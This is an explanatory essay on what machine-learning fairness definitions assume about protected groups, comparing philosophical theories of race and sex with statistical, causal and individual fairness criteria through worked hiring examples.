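# What fairness definitions in machine learning assume about protected groups, and how to state those assumptions

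## What is a fairness definition, and what is a theory of a group?

A machine learning system finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. A fairness definition is a condition, usually a mathematical one, that a system has to meet to count as treating people fairly. Most of these definitions compare how the system treats people from different groups that law or morality protects, such as groups defined by race or sex.

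Cases of visible bias prompted much of this work. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a health-risk tool that covers roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. It used the expected cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care and so spend less on it. They made up only 17.7% of the patients the tool picked for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%.

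Calculating those percentages required counting the Black patients, which required a record of who is Black. Comparisons between groups depend on such records, yet fairness definitions rarely come with an account of what makes a person a member of the group. A theory of the group supplies that account. A social model of the group is such a theory written out for a particular system. It states what makes a person a member and which social facts membership involves.

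### A hiring system and its columns

Suppose a company trains a system on a table of the people it hired over the past ten years, with one row per person. The columns for years of experience, type of degree and skills test score are the features, X. The outcome, Y, is the rating a manager gave the person after two years. For each new applicant, the system uses X to predict this rating, and the company interviews the applicants with the highest predictions. The prediction is written Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). Another column, headed "sex" or "race", is the protected attribute, A. An auditor needs A to compare groups, whether or not the system uses it to make predictions.

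It may be unclear what the entry in column A refers to. An applicant may have ticked a box, a recruiter may have guessed from a photograph, or payroll software may have copied the entry from a passport. These procedures can give different values for the same person, and it is not obvious which value, if any, is wrong.

The philosopher Charles Mills (1998), in *But What Are You Really?*, imagines a country that gives each citizen a random code at birth, called "quace", and prints it on passports and driving licences. The code is Q1, Q2 or Q3, and it has no connection with looks, parentage, wealth or past oppression. Asking a citizen "but what are you really?" after seeing the code would barely make sense, because the only possible error is clerical. A "quace" column in a dataset refers only to the code. People do ask this question about race, and they disagree about what would settle it.

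### Causal diagrams and interventions

Some fairness definitions need only the table of data. Others concern whether a person's race or sex had a causal effect on the prediction. Researchers state these using causal models, which are easiest to follow in an example that has nothing to do with race or sex.

Take three variables from the hiring system: years of experience E, test score T and the prediction Ŷ. Experience improves people's test scores, and the system uses both experience and score. A causal diagram shows this with arrows, each running from a variable to another that it directly influences: E → T, T → Ŷ and E → Ŷ. The arrows do not show how strong the influences are. A structural causal model adds that information, with one equation for each variable:

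E = U₁

T = 50 + 4E + U₂

Ŷ = T + 2E

U₁ and U₂ are background variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as a talent for tests or a bad night's sleep. Carey and Wu's formal definition has four parts: the background variables, the variables inside the model, the equations, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

An applicant with five years of experience scored 78 on the test. Five years of experience corresponds to a score of 70, so her U₂ is 8, and her prediction is 78 + 10 = 88. To intervene on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. The intervention do(T = 90) gives a prediction of 90 + 10 = 100. Her experience stays at five years because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows, and a higher test score does not add experience. The intervention do(E = 10) also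 changes her test score, to 50 + 40 + 8 = 98, so her prediction becomes 98 + 20 = 118.

Intervening to set a variable to a value differs from looking up people who already have that value. An applicant who scored 90 with U₂ at zero must have ten years of experience, and his prediction is 110, whereas the intervention do(T = 90) gave the first applicant a prediction of 100. Looking people up requires only a table of past applicants, but computing the intervention also requires the equations, which contain assumptions that the table alone may be unable to confirm.

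The procedure also assumes modularity, which means that one equation can change while the others stay the same. This is easy to picture for a test score, because an examiner could re-mark the paper. If we add A to the diagram, with arrows into experience and test score, we can write do(A = a) as easily as do(T = 90), but its meaning is much less clear. It might mean a different skin colour, a different name on the application, or a different life from birth. Choosing among these requires some view of what race or sex is.

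### What race might be

Essentialism is the oldest of the modern views. The philosopher Ron Mallon, whose classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* follows, divides the idea of a racial essence into three claims: the essence is a heritable biological feature, all and only members of the race have it, and it explains their behaviour, character and culture. According to Mills, an essentialist who traces culture to biology must think that Black American culture would be basically the same if Africans had come as voluntary immigrants and had never been enslaved. Scientists and philosophers now agree that racial essences do not exist. Skin tone varies gradually across populations, blood types vary independently of skin colour, and genes pass on specific traits rather than a general racial character.

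Sceptics such as Naomi Zack and, in his earlier work, Anthony Appiah conclude that there are no races. They argue that the word "race" could refer only to discrete biological groups. Some groups, such as the Amish, are isolated enough to come close, but nobody calls them races, and the groups on the census form do not qualify. On this view, the labels in the company's race column do not refer to actual races. Appiah later gave the labels more weight, arguing that a label works as a social identity when people apply it to others, identify with it themselves and treat one another according to it. A sceptic who accepts this can still want the company to keep the column as a record of social identity.

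Population naturalists also reject essences, but they point out that biologists recognise species without finding a gene that all and only the members share. Human populations might likewise be real and have blurred edges. Quayshawn Spencer defends a version of this view that bears on American hiring data. Population geneticists have identified five continental populations, and in his view these match the racial categories of the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standard for federal forms. If he is right, a data column that uses those categories refers to biological populations. But clustering software returns as many groups as the researcher requests. Requesting four produces European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, while requesting two leaves only the African and Amerindian groups. Spencer also limits his claim to one of several meanings of "race".

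An inherent-trait account is more modest still. It holds that membership consists in a feature that the individual has apart from social relations, and this feature need not explain anything else about the person. In *A framework for the metaphysics of race*, Korman (2024) calls biological accounts "deflationist" if they appeal only to appearance, ancestry or both. On Michael Hardimon's "minimalist" concept, for example, race is essentially just differences in shape and colour that correspond to where people's ancestors lived. Ancestry does relate a person to other people, but by descent, which doesn't depend on how a society treats it. Population naturalism is also an inherent-trait account, with genetic ancestry as the feature.

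An inherent trait of this kind is not an essence. Dark skin is heritable, so it meets the first of Mallon's conditions. It fails the second because some people whom Americans class as Black have light skin and many whom they class as Asian have dark skin. It fails the third because it explains nothing about character. The evidence against essences therefore does not refute the inherent-trait account, but critics of causal fairness definitions do not always distinguish the two. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, suggest that asking what a system would have predicted had a person's race been different may leave room only for a view of races as "essential and physical attributes". Showing that this question requires race to be physical would not show that it requires race to be essential.

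Constructionists hold that races are real but social. They disagree about what society determines. Thin constructionists think ancestry and appearance determine who belongs to a race, and society determines the consequences of belonging. A thin constructionist and someone who believes in inherent traits could fill in the company's race column identically. One person could also hold both views, because thin constructionism adds a claim about the consequences of membership to the other view's claim about who is a member.

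Thick constructionists put social facts into membership itself. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, gives a definition in three clauses. A group is racialized in a given context when its members are exactly those people

- whom others observe or imagine to have bodily features that they take as evidence of ancestry from a certain region;
- whom the background ideology, because of those features, marks out for a position that is in fact subordinate or privileged;
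- whose subordination or privilege is partly due to the first two facts.

On this definition, the Irish in the United States were once a race and no longer are, although neither their ancestry nor their looks have changed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports a different account by Paul Taylor, in which a person's race consists of their appearance, their ancestry and their position within the social conditions that correlate with these, including employment, insurance and housing. This is a problem for the hiring table, because employment history is one of the features in X, so on Taylor's account X includes part of what A consists of.

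The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mills among the thin constructionists, while Mossé and colleagues count him as thick. Mills names seven criteria that people use to assign race: bodily appearance, ancestry, awareness of one's ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Public awareness and culture are social facts, so the thick reading seems better, at least if the criteria determine a person's race and don't merely guide people's guesses about it.

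Thick accounts also face objections. Joshua Glasgow argues that race cannot consist in social facts because, whichever ones we pick, we can imagine race remaining without them. This objection is stronger against accounts that claim to describe the ordinary concept of race than against Haslanger's. She says she is not trying to capture what people ordinarily mean and wants a concept that is useful in fighting injustice. Another objection is that, on a thick account, a person could change race by moving to a different neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can be one constituent of race even if changing it is not enough to change the person's race. Chike Jeffers, himself a constructionist, objects to making hierarchy essential to race. He thinks races could outlast racism as cultural groups, which Haslanger's definition rules out.

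### What sex and gender might be

If the column's heading is "sex", the first question is whether it records sex or gender. Many feminist philosophers use "sex" for biological features such as chromosomes and anatomy, and "gender" for social role, position or identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* traces the distinction to opposition to biological determinism. In 1889 Geddes and Thompson claimed that women's metabolism conserves energy and thereby makes them passive and uninterested in politics. Their theory resembles racial essentialism because it uses one underlying bodily state to explain character and social role. Someone who says only that a female is a person with certain anatomy names an inherent trait but doesn't claim that it explains character or social role.

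A column with two values oversimplifies even the anatomical criterion. Sports officials barred the athlete Maria Patiño from women's competition when a test found XY chromosomes, although she had female genitalia and everyone, herself included, had always considered her female. She contested the decision and won. Anne Fausto-Sterling estimates that 1.7% of people do not fit neatly into the usual two classes. Alison Stone treats sex as a cluster of features. A person counts as female by having enough of the typical ones, and no single feature is necessary. The philosopher Ásta goes further and describes sex as a legal status that authorities confer by entering a sex in official documents, on medical advice, with the aim of tracking physical features. Even if one rejects this as a theory of sex, it fits data copied from passports, because the company would be recording a status that authorities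 conferred.

Haslanger defines a woman as someone whom her society systematically subordinates and marks out for that treatment by observed or imagined bodily features, taken as evidence of a female reproductive role. She accepts that sex may be a matter of intrinsic physical features but denies that gender is. There could therefore be females who are not women in her sense, and a column of Fs and Ms would not identify them. Elizabeth Spelman argues that gender is not separable from race and class, because women share no "golden nugget of womanness" underneath their other differences. Her argument casts doubt on recording sex and race in separate columns, since an analyst who reads the "sex" column without the "race" column may group together people in quite different social positions.

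### Two meanings of "socially constructed"

Haslanger (2017), in *The Sex/Gender Distinction and the Social Construction of Reality*, observes that people broadly accept that gender is socially constructed, but that the meaning of this claim is controversial and often unclear. The main ambiguity is between causing and constituting. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008), social activity causally constructs a thing if it brings the thing about, keeps it in existence or controls the typical properties of its kind. It constitutively constructs a thing if the thing could not be of that kind without the activity. Watches are causally constructed because people make them, but an object with the same works that had always lain on a heath is at least conceivable. A cocktail party is constitutively constructed because a gathering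 is a cocktail party only if somebody regards it as one.

Theories of gender differ in this way. Kate Millett gives a causal explanation of feminine and masculine traits, which she attributes to upbringing. Catharine MacKinnon defines women and men by their positions in a sexual hierarchy, so without the hierarchy there would be no women or men in her sense. If women in the hiring data have fewer years of experience because others expect them to look after children, that characteristic is causally constructed, and a modeller can draw the causal relation as an arrow. But if occupying a subordinate position in the labour market is part of what it is to be a woman, it would be a mistake to draw an arrow from one to the other, just as it would be to draw one from being a bachelor to being unmarried.

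The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* draws a further distinction, independent of this one, between what sets up a category and what membership in it consists in. The American one-drop rule, under which any Black ancestry makes a person Black, shows how the two can differ. Mills attributes the rule to a political motive, keeping the children of mixed unions subordinate, but the rule's condition for membership is purely descent. Someone can therefore believe that people drew every racial boundary for political reasons and also that, given those boundaries, a person's race is a matter of ancestry. If a company writes "race is a social construct" in its documentation, that statement doesn't explain what its race column records.

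### Three senses of "presuppose"

The objection that a fairness definition presupposes a theory of race can mean three things. A formal presupposition is required to compute the definition, an interpretive presupposition is required for it to mean what its users claim, and a normative presupposition is required for it to be worth enforcing. In each sense, one can ask whether the definition requires any theory of the group and, if so, whether only an inherent-trait account will do.

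A fairness definition often places few formal requirements on the group variable. Suppose the company compares the share of applicants it interviews from each group. The program that does this needs a group column with at least two values. If Mills's random codes replaced race in that column, the program would still compute interview rates for Q1, Q2 and Q3. A causal definition also needs a set of equations in which A appears, but a modeller could write such equations for quace too.

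The interpretive sense matters when the company announces that it interviews women and men at equal rates. For this to be true, the column has to track women and men. If recruiters filled it in by guessing from first names, the figure describes people whose names recruiters read as female or male, which may or may not be close enough. Causal claims require more interpretation. Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss an applicant called Nora and the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Anyone who asserts this needs some idea of the Nora who is not Latina, including whether she keeps her name, school and neighbourhood. She could keep all three on an inherent-trait account, but on a thick account some of them may have to change too. Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask modellers to state what they leave out when they translate a person's race into a random variable,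 which is another question of interpretation.

As for the normative sense, no one would spend money to equalise interview rates across quace codes, even though the calculation is sound and the resulting claim would be true. Equal rates across race or sex seem worth having because of something about race and sex, and people disagree about what that is. Haslanger recommends starting with what people need the concept for. A company that wants to make up for past exclusion has reason to care about social position, while one that wants to stop recruiters from reacting to faces has reason to care about appearance, whatever race turns out to be.

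The link between the purpose and the theory may also be weaker than it looks. Korman notes that we can answer the question of who should benefit from affirmative action separately from the question of what race is, even if the answers sometimes bear on each other. Appiah, for example, calls himself "against races" but "for racial identities", and thinks people may rightly organise along racial lines to combat racism. He could consistently deny that the company's race column refers to races and still want the company to meet a fairness constraint on that column.

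## What do statistical definitions assume about group membership?

A statistical definition of fairness uses only the observed distribution of attributes, predictions and outcomes, so an auditor can check it from a table without writing causal equations. Researchers have proposed dozens of these definitions. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) follows a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in sorting those that compare groups under three criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency.

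### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the hiring system recommends a person, and Y = 1 mean that the person's manager gives them a good rating. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in group a whom the system recommends.

Independence, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires this share to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

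Separation, also called equalized odds, compares people who have the same outcome. Among people with good ratings, the system must recommend the same share of each group, and the same goes for people without good ratings:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Sufficiency compares people who have the same prediction, r. The same share of each group must turn out to have good ratings:

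P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = r, A = b), for every r

If the system gives probability scores, calibration within groups also requires that, in each group, the share of people with a given score who have good ratings equals that score. For example, 80% of the people in any group who score 0.8 must have good ratings. Calibration within groups is nearly equivalent to sufficiency, because an analyst can calibrate scores that satisfy sufficiency by relabelling them.

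The criteria usually conflict when good ratings are more common in one group than in another. Suppose an auditor runs the system on 100 past employees in group a, 60 of whom have good ratings, and 100 in group b, 30 of whom have good ratings. In both groups the system recommends 80% of the people with good ratings and 20% of the rest, so separation holds. It recommends 48 + 8 = 56 people in group a and 24 + 14 = 38 in group b, which violates independence. Of the people it recommends, 86% in group a and 63% in group b have good ratings, which violates sufficiency.

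Grazioso and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ. The two sides disagreed about which rates to compare, not about who counts as Black.

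### What the formulas need from the group column

In all these formulas, A appears only to the right of the vertical bar, where "A = a" selects rows by group. The program then computes the share of the selected rows that have a certain prediction or outcome. Renaming the groups doesn't change the results. The auditor could also compute all three criteria for applicants grouped by odd and even application numbers.

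*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines statistical parity between any two sets of people, S and T. For a yes-or-no decision, parity holds "up to bias ε" if the two sets' acceptance rates differ by at most ε. S is usually a protected group in the paper's examples, but the definition doesn't require it to be.

The group column does have to meet some conditions:

- everyone has a label;
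- no one is in two groups;
- the labels work the same way when the company trains the system and when it uses it.

A person who leaves the race question blank is either left out of the rates or put in a group called "unknown", whose members may have nothing else in common. The company also needs a rule for people who tick both "Black" and "white", such as putting them in a separate category. If it wants to combine race with sex, it can make one group for each combination, as Grazioso and colleagues do, so that five races and two sexes give ten groups. If applicants in the training data reported their own race but recruiters now guess it from photographs, a system that satisfied independence in training may not satisfy it in use.

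Labels can stay stable while people's traits change, as long as the labelling procedure stays the same, so requiring stable labels doesn't favour an inherent-trait account of the group. An auditor can compare homeowners with tenants even though people move between the groups and nobody thinks renting is an inherent trait. These conditions also cause no special trouble for a thick constructionist, who holds that social facts are part of membership. She might warn that a label in ten-year-old records no longer marks the social position it once did, but she could still compute every rate.

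### One set of decisions, two gaps

Grazioso and colleagues distinguish a protected ground, a category in anti-discrimination law, from the variable that represents it in data. The variable may be missing, or an analyst may have inferred it from something else. A constructed example shows how much can depend on this representation.

Of 100 applicants, 40 identify as members of a group, and the company hires 16 of them. It hires 30 of the other 60. The hiring rates are 40% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose that observers, who go by appearance, class 10 of the self-identified members as non-members, and that the company hired 8 of these 10. Moving them from one group to the other changes both rates:

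| Who counts as a member | Members hired | Non-members hired | Gap | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who identify as members | 16 of 40 (40%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 points | 0.80 |
| People whom observers class as members | 8 of 30 (27%) | 38 of 70 (54%) | 28 points | 0.49 |

The last column matters because of the four-fifths rule, a US guideline. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, say it requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's. The company just passes with the applicants' own labels and fails badly with the observers' labels, although it made the same 46 hires both times. These numbers are invented, but researchers comparing ways of recording race in real datasets also find that the measured gap can change with the method.

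Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on what the company wants to claim. If it wants to say how it treats people who identify as members, the gap is 10 points. If it worries that recruiters react to faces, the observers' labels are more informative, since the company hired 80% of the members whom observers did not recognise as members and 27% of those they did. Someone who thinks ancestry determines membership could treat both sets of labels as evidence and want to check family records in doubtful cases.

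The larger gap doesn't prove that recruiters discriminated by appearance. The 10 applicants may have had more experience than the other 30. Or the observers may have known whom the company hired and been more likely to classify those applicants as non-members, in which case the hiring decisions affected the labels.

### Do equal scores mean the same thing?

People can also claim too much for a statistic when nobody disputes the labels. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups does not guarantee that a score will "mean the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to, because each person belongs to many groups. Supporters of calibration within groups often say that it does.

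She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to people who differ in race, age and sex. Among the Black people with this score, 80% have the outcome that the tool predicts. The figure is also 80% among the white people, the 35-year-olds and the 20-year-olds, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the figure is 92.5% among the men and 67.5% among the women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, also scores 8. Her probability of having the outcome is 80% if we consider her race or her age, 67.5% if we consider her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Calibration by race does not determine which figure to use. This is an old problem in probability theory, called the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and something has to determine which frequency applies to that person.

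Hu argues that calibration by race can make scores mean the same thing only if race is the right reference class for every person. If it were, learning that Emily is a woman, or that she has a disability, should never change anyone's estimate. Even someone who thinks race is an inherent trait has no reason to believe that race is always the right class. And if we had a method for finding each person's right class, we could look up the frequency in that class and would not need the assurance of calibration.

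A defender of calibration could make the weaker claim that scores mean the same thing on average for the two groups. Hu accepts that this can be computed but thinks it is much less valuable, because scores are given to individuals, none of whom is the average member of their group. She allows that calibration by race may have some other justification, for example as a way to detect problems that need further investigation.

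### Why race and not handedness?

Statistical fairness definitions can be calculated for any division of people, so the реason to demand parity for race and not for odd and even application numbers must come from elsewhere. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider an employer who rejects every left-handed applicant. This would be arbitrary, but they think we might not object beyond that. If left-handed people also had trouble getting education, credit and housing, handedness would start to deserve special concern. Race and sex deserve it because many societies have used them to organise access to opportunities in all these areas. Race also passes from parents to children, so the disadvantage can begin at birth.

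This reason depends on how a society treats a group, but that treatment need not be part of what membership is. Thin constructionists, who think society determines only the consequences of membership, can demand parity because of those consequences. People who hold an inherent-trait account can too, provided they accept that racism exists.

The chapter also gives six explanations of why discrimination is wrong, which affect how to define the group. If discrimination is wrong because decision makers are prejudiced, it matters whom they take to be a member. If it is wrong because it demeans people, it matters what a decision communicates about the group's status. If it is wrong because it compounds past injustice, it matters who suffered that injustice or inherited its effects, which may exclude recent immigrants who share the group's ancestry. Two other explanations, that decision makers rely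 on irrelevant characteristics and that they generalise too coarsely, could apply to almost any group.

The remaining explanation is that people have no control over the characteristic. This comes closest to treating group membership as an inherent trait, but people may also have no control over how others classify them or where they grew up. It also doesn't explain why religious discrimination is wrong, since people can change their religion. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider none of the six explanations complete. A company that enforces parity therefore has to decide which of these wrongs it wants to prevent before it can say whether its labels identify the right people.

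Hu reports the philosopher Benjamin Eva's view that an algorithm need only treat certain significant groups fairly, and that groups are significant because of their social, political, economic and historical origins and effects. Eva describes a tool that predicts risk for young and old drivers. Among drivers with a score of 1/20, the true risk is 3/80 for the young and 1/40 for the old, so the tool overstates the old drivers' risk more than the young drivers'. Among drivers with a score of 1/10, the error favours the old drivers, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the tool is fair to old drivers, because age groups are significant but combinations of age and credit score are not. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit, who does worse than a comparable young driver. The choice of significant groups therefore also determines whose complaints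 an audit can miss.

### Assumptions about why groups differ

If the system recommends fewer women than men, whether the company should correct the difference depends partly on why it exists. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that fairness methods rest on unstated assumptions about why such differences exist, and try to state them mathematically.

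"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" distinguishes three "spaces", each a set of points with a distance between any two. The construct space contains what the decision maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The observed space contains what the decision maker can measure, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the results, such as offers and rejections.

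One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people is nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space, so people who look similar in the data really are similar. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues measure the difference between the groups' distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. If three women have job knowledge of 3, 5 and 7, and three men have 4, 6 and 8, the distance is 1.

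These assumptions support different methods. If what you see is what you get, a company can be fair by giving similar decisions to people with similar data, and forcing equal results for groups would be unfair to individuals. If the groups are equal but the measurements distort one more than the other, giving similar decisions to people with similar data passes the distortion on, and the way to avoid discrimination is to force equal results. Friedler and colleagues mention research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. A college that accepts this evidence has a reason to doubt that differences in scores reflect differences in ability.

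Demographic parity fits the assumption that "we're all equal." Separation and sufficiency use the recorded outcome as their standard, so they make most sense if the record is accurate, an assumption called "what you see is what you get." *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies both assumptions to outcomes, in this case students' grades. "We're all equal" then means that the grade a student would have received without discrimination does not depend on the group, and "what you see is what you get" means that this grade is the same as the one the student received. If the recorded grades differ by group, the two assumptions cannot both be true.

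Friedler and colleagues need only a division of people into sets. They call group membership "a characteristic of an individual", but that doesn't commit them to an inherent-trait account, since being a tenant is also a characteristic of an individual. Their assumptions are about why groups differ, and people with different theories of membership can agree about that. But an essentialist who thinks a racial essence explains ability would have to deny that the groups are equal, while someone who thinks race is just ancestry would not, since ancestry may have nothing to do with ability.

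Thick accounts make the equality assumption harder to interpret. On Paul Taylor's account, for example, race is partly a matter of a person's position in employment and housing. That position may well affect how much the person knows about a job, so the groups may not be equal in current job knowledge. But Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and that the decision maker should treat them as if they didn't differ. A thick constructionist can support parity on this second reading. The mathematics is the same on both readings, so enforcing parity doesn't show whether a company is making a factual claim or a moral one.

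### Leaving out the group column

Fairness through unawareness requires a system to make its decisions without any protected attributes, so no one would need to decide or record who belongs to a group. The usual objection is that other features can reveal the same information. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own stated preference would not hide it.

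Ignoring group membership can also lead to worse choices. Dwork and colleagues imagine a society in which one group steers its most talented students into engineering and the other steers them into finance. An organisation that knows only the second group's habits looks for people who studied economics. It could accept the same share of each group and still miss the most talented members of the first.

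Unawareness requires someone to decide which columns record the group, rather than who belongs to it. If race is an inherent trait, the company could delete the race column and perhaps any photographs. On Taylor's account, it is unclear where to stop deleting, because employment history and address record part of what race is. A company that deleted all such columns might have little left to predict with.

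### Similar treatment for similar people

Individual fairness takes a different approach. Dwork and colleagues require that a system treat similar people similarly. A classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a measure d states how far apart two people are for the task. For every pair of people x and y, the classifier must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between their probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

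This formula has no group variable, but what it requires depends on the distance d. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone says which likenesses matter. Suppose a woman has four years of experience and took a career break to look after a child, while a man has six years of experience and took no break. To set the distance between them, someone has to decide whether her missing two years reflect a difference in ability or a social expectation about women.

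Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would usually impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They also expect it to be public and open to revision. They suggest that machine learning could work out distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight. Later papers also involve people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that choosing the measure could require sociologists and legal scholars, and *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) approximates it by asking a fair-minded human "arbiter" a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom.

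Individual fairness can also permit large differences between groups. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a group S makes up a tenth of the population, or 100 people out of 1,000. The measure divides people into classes by credit score, and the low-score class contains 90 members of S and 90 of the other 900 people. If the bank shows the worse loan offer to the whole low-score class, 90% of S and 10% of everyone else will see it. This satisfies the definition because the bank has treated similar people identically.

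Someone who thinks the scores reflect unequal access to resources may object to this result. Dwork and colleagues suggest that designers could then change the similarity measure so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. This change requires dividing people into groups and taking a view about why the groups differ. Individual fairness thus moves both questions into the similarity measure, where they may be harder to see unless the designers explain their choices.

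### Every subgroup that a program can describe

A company can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex and still treat Black women badly. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and the company hires 60 of the Black men, 20 of the Black women, 20 of the white men and 60 of the white women. The hiring rate is 40% for each race and each sex, yet a white woman is three times as likely to get the job as a Black woman. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result.

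Their remedy, as Grazioso and colleagues describe it, is to require parity for every subgroup in a large class, such as all combinations of values of the protected attributes. They weight each disparity by the subgroup's size. For false positives, the auditor takes the share of all people who are in the subgroup and have a negative outcome, and multiplies it by the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. The product must not exceed a limit, γ. With γ at 0.008, a subgroup for which this share is 1% passes with a difference of 50 percentage points (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005), while one for which it is 20% fails with a difference of 5 points (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01).

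The weighting accounts for unreliable estimates in small subgroups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that noise in small combined groups often produces apparent violations on standard measures. But members of a small subgroup could still suffer a large disparity that the test permits.

Multicalibration extends calibration in a similar way. The scores must be approximately calibrated within each set of people in a collection the designer chooses. The sets may overlap, so the condition that no one is in two groups no longer applies, and they need not involve protected attributes. The collection could include every set, such as applicants over 50 with short commutes, that a program of limited size can pick out from the features. Membership in such a group depends only on whether a person's features meet the program's criteria.

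The designer still has to limit the collection of groups. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong. She concludes that multicalibration may improve accuracy but doesn't establish what a person's score means unless it solves the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the reference class problem is not really a problem because one can choose a method that guarantees calibration on the sets one is interested in. That may be a good answer to the question about probability, but someone still has to decide which sets are of interest.

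Subgroup fairness and multicalibration thus do not need a theory of each group, but they depend on which attributes or sets are chosen. If a program cannot identify a racial group even roughly from the features in the data, the collection of sets will not include that group, and the guarantee will not cover it as a group.

### Training for the worst-served people

Some training methods need no group labels. The developer chooses a minimum share of the population, say 20%, and trains the system to minimize the average error for whichever 20% of people it serves worst. Suppose the errors for ten people are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The worst-served 20% are the last two people, whose average error is 7. Any group containing at least two of the ten must have an average error of 7 or less, because those two have the highest errors. Reducing this number lowers the upper limit on average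 error for any group that large, whether it is women, Black applicants or a group nobody has thought of.

Of the definitions considered here, this one comes closest to avoiding the question of membership, because the developer doesn't need group labels, a similarity measure between people or a list of sets. But the choice of 20% determines how large a group must be for the limit to apply, so a group that makes up 3% of applicants could do worse than the limit. The worst-served people may also have nothing in common apart from unusual careers or mistakes in their records.

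The limit also applies to prediction error, not equal treatment. If managers underrate women, a system that accurately predicts those low ratings makes small errors for women, so training for the worst-served 20% won't correct the bias. Someone would have to identify the women in the data to discover it.

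## How does the way a group is recorded change measured unfairness?

Identifying the women or the Black applicants in a dataset is a form of measurement, and measurement errors can affect one group more than another. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends that fairness researchers check for such errors with measurement modelling, a method from the quantitative social sciences. The method separates a concept, such as race, from its operationalization, the procedure that turns the concept into recorded values. The researcher then tests how well those values capture the concept.

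### From a concept to a column

Jacobs and Wallach begin with height. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. With a good ruler the errors tend to cancel out, so the average of many measurements approaches h. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. An analyst who assumed that the errors cancel out would overestimate the difference in height between men and women.

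Measuring height requires some decisions about the concept, such as whether shoes count. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from indicators such as income, education and occupation. Race is like height if it consists of visible features, but more like socioeconomic status if it depends partly on social position.

The first test of a measurement is reliability, which asks whether repeating the procedure gives the same result if the thing measured hasn't changed. The second is validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven questions:

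- Do the values look plausible? (face validity)
- Does the procedure capture all of the concept and nothing else? (content validity)
- Do the values agree with established measures of the same concept? (convergent validity)
- Do they avoid capturing other concepts by accident? (discriminant validity)
- Do they predict related facts that the procedure did not use? (predictive validity)
- Do they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the concept? (hypothesis validity)
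- What happens when people use them? (consequential validity)

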